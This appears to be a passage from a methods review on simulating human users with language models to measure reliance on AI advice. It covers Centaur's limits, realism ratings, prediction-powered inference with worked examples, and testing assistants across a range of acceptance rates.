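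The researchers left one in ten participants out of the training data and measured the probability Centaur assigned to the choices those people made. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in some experiments unlike those it had trained on, including one with logical reasoning questions based on a law-school admission test. Bo and colleagues used the same kind of question to measure overreliance, but Centaur's test did not include AI advice.

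In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was always given what the person had actually done up to that point. A simulated user has to make every choice itself, and its earlier choices affect what happens later. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but bad at generating a whole series of choices.

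A model can predict a person's decisions accurately and still be a poor simulated user. In an invented example, a person accepts an AI assistant's first ten answers, discovers a mistake, and rejects the next ten. A simple model predicts that the person will always repeat their previous decision. From the second answer onwards, it gets 18 of the 19 decisions right and misses only the switch. But when the same model plays the user, it repeats its own previous decision. If it accepts the first answer, it accepts all twenty, however many mistakes the assistant makes.

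Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem in Centaur. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap without warning after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, although the choices came from a standard learning model, not from people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched.

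The second task tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people when it played this game by itself. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's share of best choices did not change over the game the way people's did. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain the disagreement. In the third task, which wasn't in Centaur's training data, players sort cards by an unstated rule that changes from time to time. Centaur kept using old rules, and lost track of current ones, much more often than people did.

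None of these tasks measured reliance on AI advice, but the first is similar to deciding whether to keep trusting an assistant. A simulator trained to predict people's reliance could have the same weakness, so researchers should also test it over whole sessions in which it sees only its own earlier decisions.

### Judging realism by eye

A quicker check is to have people read simulated conversations and rate their realism. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used this as one of several checks on a test of whether chatbots support or harm users' wellbeing. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten chatbots, and experts within the project rated a sample of the simulated users for realism.

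Each simulated user also had a hidden goal of getting the chatbot to fail. In one scenario, a simulated learner choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the chatbot to decide, and might mention an approaching deadline at the third turn. This puts every chatbot under comparable pressure, which suits the benchmark's purpose. But the ratings don't measure how often real learners would hand over the decision or follow a bad recommendation.

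Realistic wording does not show that a simulator relies on advice as often as people do, because a reliance rate is measured across many conversations. "Thanks, I'll do that" and "Are you sure?" are both natural replies to wrong advice, so a simulator that chose the first 20% of the time could write as naturally as one that chose it 80% of the time. A rater could count the replies in a large sample, but would need data from people to know whether the rate was right.

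Raters' expectations can also be wrong. People tend to think others are more rational than they really are, so a simulated user who questions every AI mistake may seem more realistic than one who accepts most of them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies that treated raters' failure to tell simulated text from human text as evidence that the simulation was valid. Such ratings are more useful for finding obvious faults, such as a simulated customer who introduces itself as the service agent.

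### Correcting simulated results with human data

Hullman and colleagues argue that it isn't safe to simply replace people with a model, however similar the two are. They cite a demonstration in which a model's predictions were right 90% of the time, but an effect estimated from them was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model makes different errors in different conditions. For example, a simulator could match most individual decisions and still get the effect of a warning wrong because it made more mistakes when the warning was shown.

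They recommend collecting some human data and using it to correct the simulated results. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. The researcher runs the simulator on many cases and collects human decisions for a small sample of them. The estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between people and the simulator on the paired cases:

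$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the person accepted the advice in paired case $i$ and 0 otherwise, $f_i$ is the simulator's decision in the same case, and $\tilde f_j$ is its decision in one of the $N$ other cases.

Suppose people accept 55% of an assistant's wrong advice and a simulator accepts 22%. A researcher shows 200 people one piece of wrong advice each, then runs the simulator on the same 200 cases and on 10,000 others. By chance, the advice in the 200 cases is a little more persuasive than usual, so people accept 57% of it and the simulator 24%. On the other 10,000, the simulator accepts 22%. The corrected estimate adds the gap between people and the simulator on the 200 cases to the simulator's rate on the 10,000, which gives 22 + (57 − 24) = 55%.

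The correction removes the simulator's error of 33 points, so the simulator's usefulness depends on whether it tends to accept the same pieces of advice as people. The 200 human decisions alone give a standard error of 3.5 points. If the correlation between human and simulated decisions in the same case is 0.2, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points. The researcher would then do better to use only the human decisions, because subtracting a weakly related simulated decision adds more noise than it removes.

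A later version of the method solves this by giving the simulator a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{other}} - \bar f_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is people's acceptance rate in the paired cases, $\bar f_{\text{paired}}$ is the simulator's rate in the same cases, and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is its rate in the other cases.

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With many simulated cases, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb for the number of people a study can save. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.24 and the variance falls by only 4%, which makes the 200 people as informative as 208. At a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36%,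 which makes the 200 people as informative as about 312.

However, a simulator that only accepts or rejects can't reach a correlation of 0.6 in this example. Even if people had accepted the advice in every case where the simulator did, the difference between their acceptance rate (55%) and the simulator's (22%) would limit the correlation to 0.48. The simulator could achieve a higher correlation by giving a probability of acceptance, as in Wang and Hu's second protocol.

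People's unpredictability also limits how accurately a simulator can predict individual responses. Suppose people accept wrong advice 35% of the time on half of the questions and 75% on the other half. A simulator given these exact rates, but no information about each person, would produce predictions that correlate with individual responses at only 0.40 and explain 16% of the variance. To do better, it would need information about each person, such as their confidence and their first answer, which the two-stage experiment already collects.

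The savings in human data have been small in practice. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Another study, which used two large surveys, gained up to 14%. Neither study involved AI advice.

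Whether this gain is worth the trouble depends on how much participants are paid. At the $1.28 per person that Bo and colleagues paid, needing eight fewer people at a correlation of 0.2 would save about $10, and needing 112 fewer at 0.6 would save about $144. The savings would be much larger in a study of doctors.

The method also has requirements that reliance experiments don't always meet. The paired cases and the participants must be typical of the cases and people the researcher wants to study, so data from online workers can't correct a simulation of doctors. The researcher can't have trained the simulator on the human data used to correct it. Research on the method has mostly assumed independent observations, but reliance experiments often ask one person many questions.

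A researcher comparing several interfaces would need paired cases for each, since a correction learned from one might not apply to another. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) uses the variance that remains after the best weighting to measure how hard each question is to correct. The researcher could use this measure to collect more human data for the interfaces where the simulator predicts people worst. But the method can't replace human data for an interface that nobody has used. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, concludes that simulated participants should amplify human ones rather than fully replace them.

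### Testing every acceptance rate

A developer who only wants to choose between two assistants may not need simulated users that imitate people. They can test both assistants with simulated users who accept 0% of wrong advice, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and report the acceptance rates at which the ranking changes. A program would identify the assistant's recommendation and randomly decide, at the chosen rate, whether the user accepts it.

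In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Assistant A answers every question and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Assistant B gets 72 right and 4 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 24. Users accept all right advice. When they reject wrong advice or get no answer, they find the right answer themselves half the time. The table shows how many questions users get right in the end.

| Wrong advice accepted | With Assistant A | With Assistant B |
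|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| 22% | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 55% | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| 100% | 80.0 | 84.0 |

Assistant A is better for users who accept less than half of the wrong advice, and Assistant B is better for those who accept more. A test with a simulated user who accepts 22% would therefore favor A, although people who accept 55% would do slightly better with B. A developer who tested only with the simulated user would not learn that their choice depended on its acceptance rate.

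This approach makes the assumption about users explicit and shows how much it matters. If one assistant did better at every rate, the developer wouldn't need to know the human rate. In this example the developer does need to know it, but only roughly. With 200 human decisions, the 95% confidence interval around 55% would run from about 48% to 62%, which includes the rate at which the ranking changes. Anywhere in that range, choosing the wrong assistant would lead users to get at most about one more question in 100 wrong.

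No published study appears to have run such a test across the full range. A useful test would also vary how much correct advice users accept, since people who doubt wrong answers often doubt correct ones too. If users in this example accepted only 80% of correct advice and again found the answer themselves half the time after rejecting it, the ranking would change at 40% instead of 50%.

This approach can't identify the real acceptance rate, which may also differ between the assistants. People might trust Assistant B's answers more because it flags questions it can't answer. If they accepted 45% of A's wrong answers and 70% of B's, they would get 85.5 questions right with A and 84.6 with B. The developer would then choose the wrong assistant by assuming 55% for both, even if that was the average rate in an earlier study of people.
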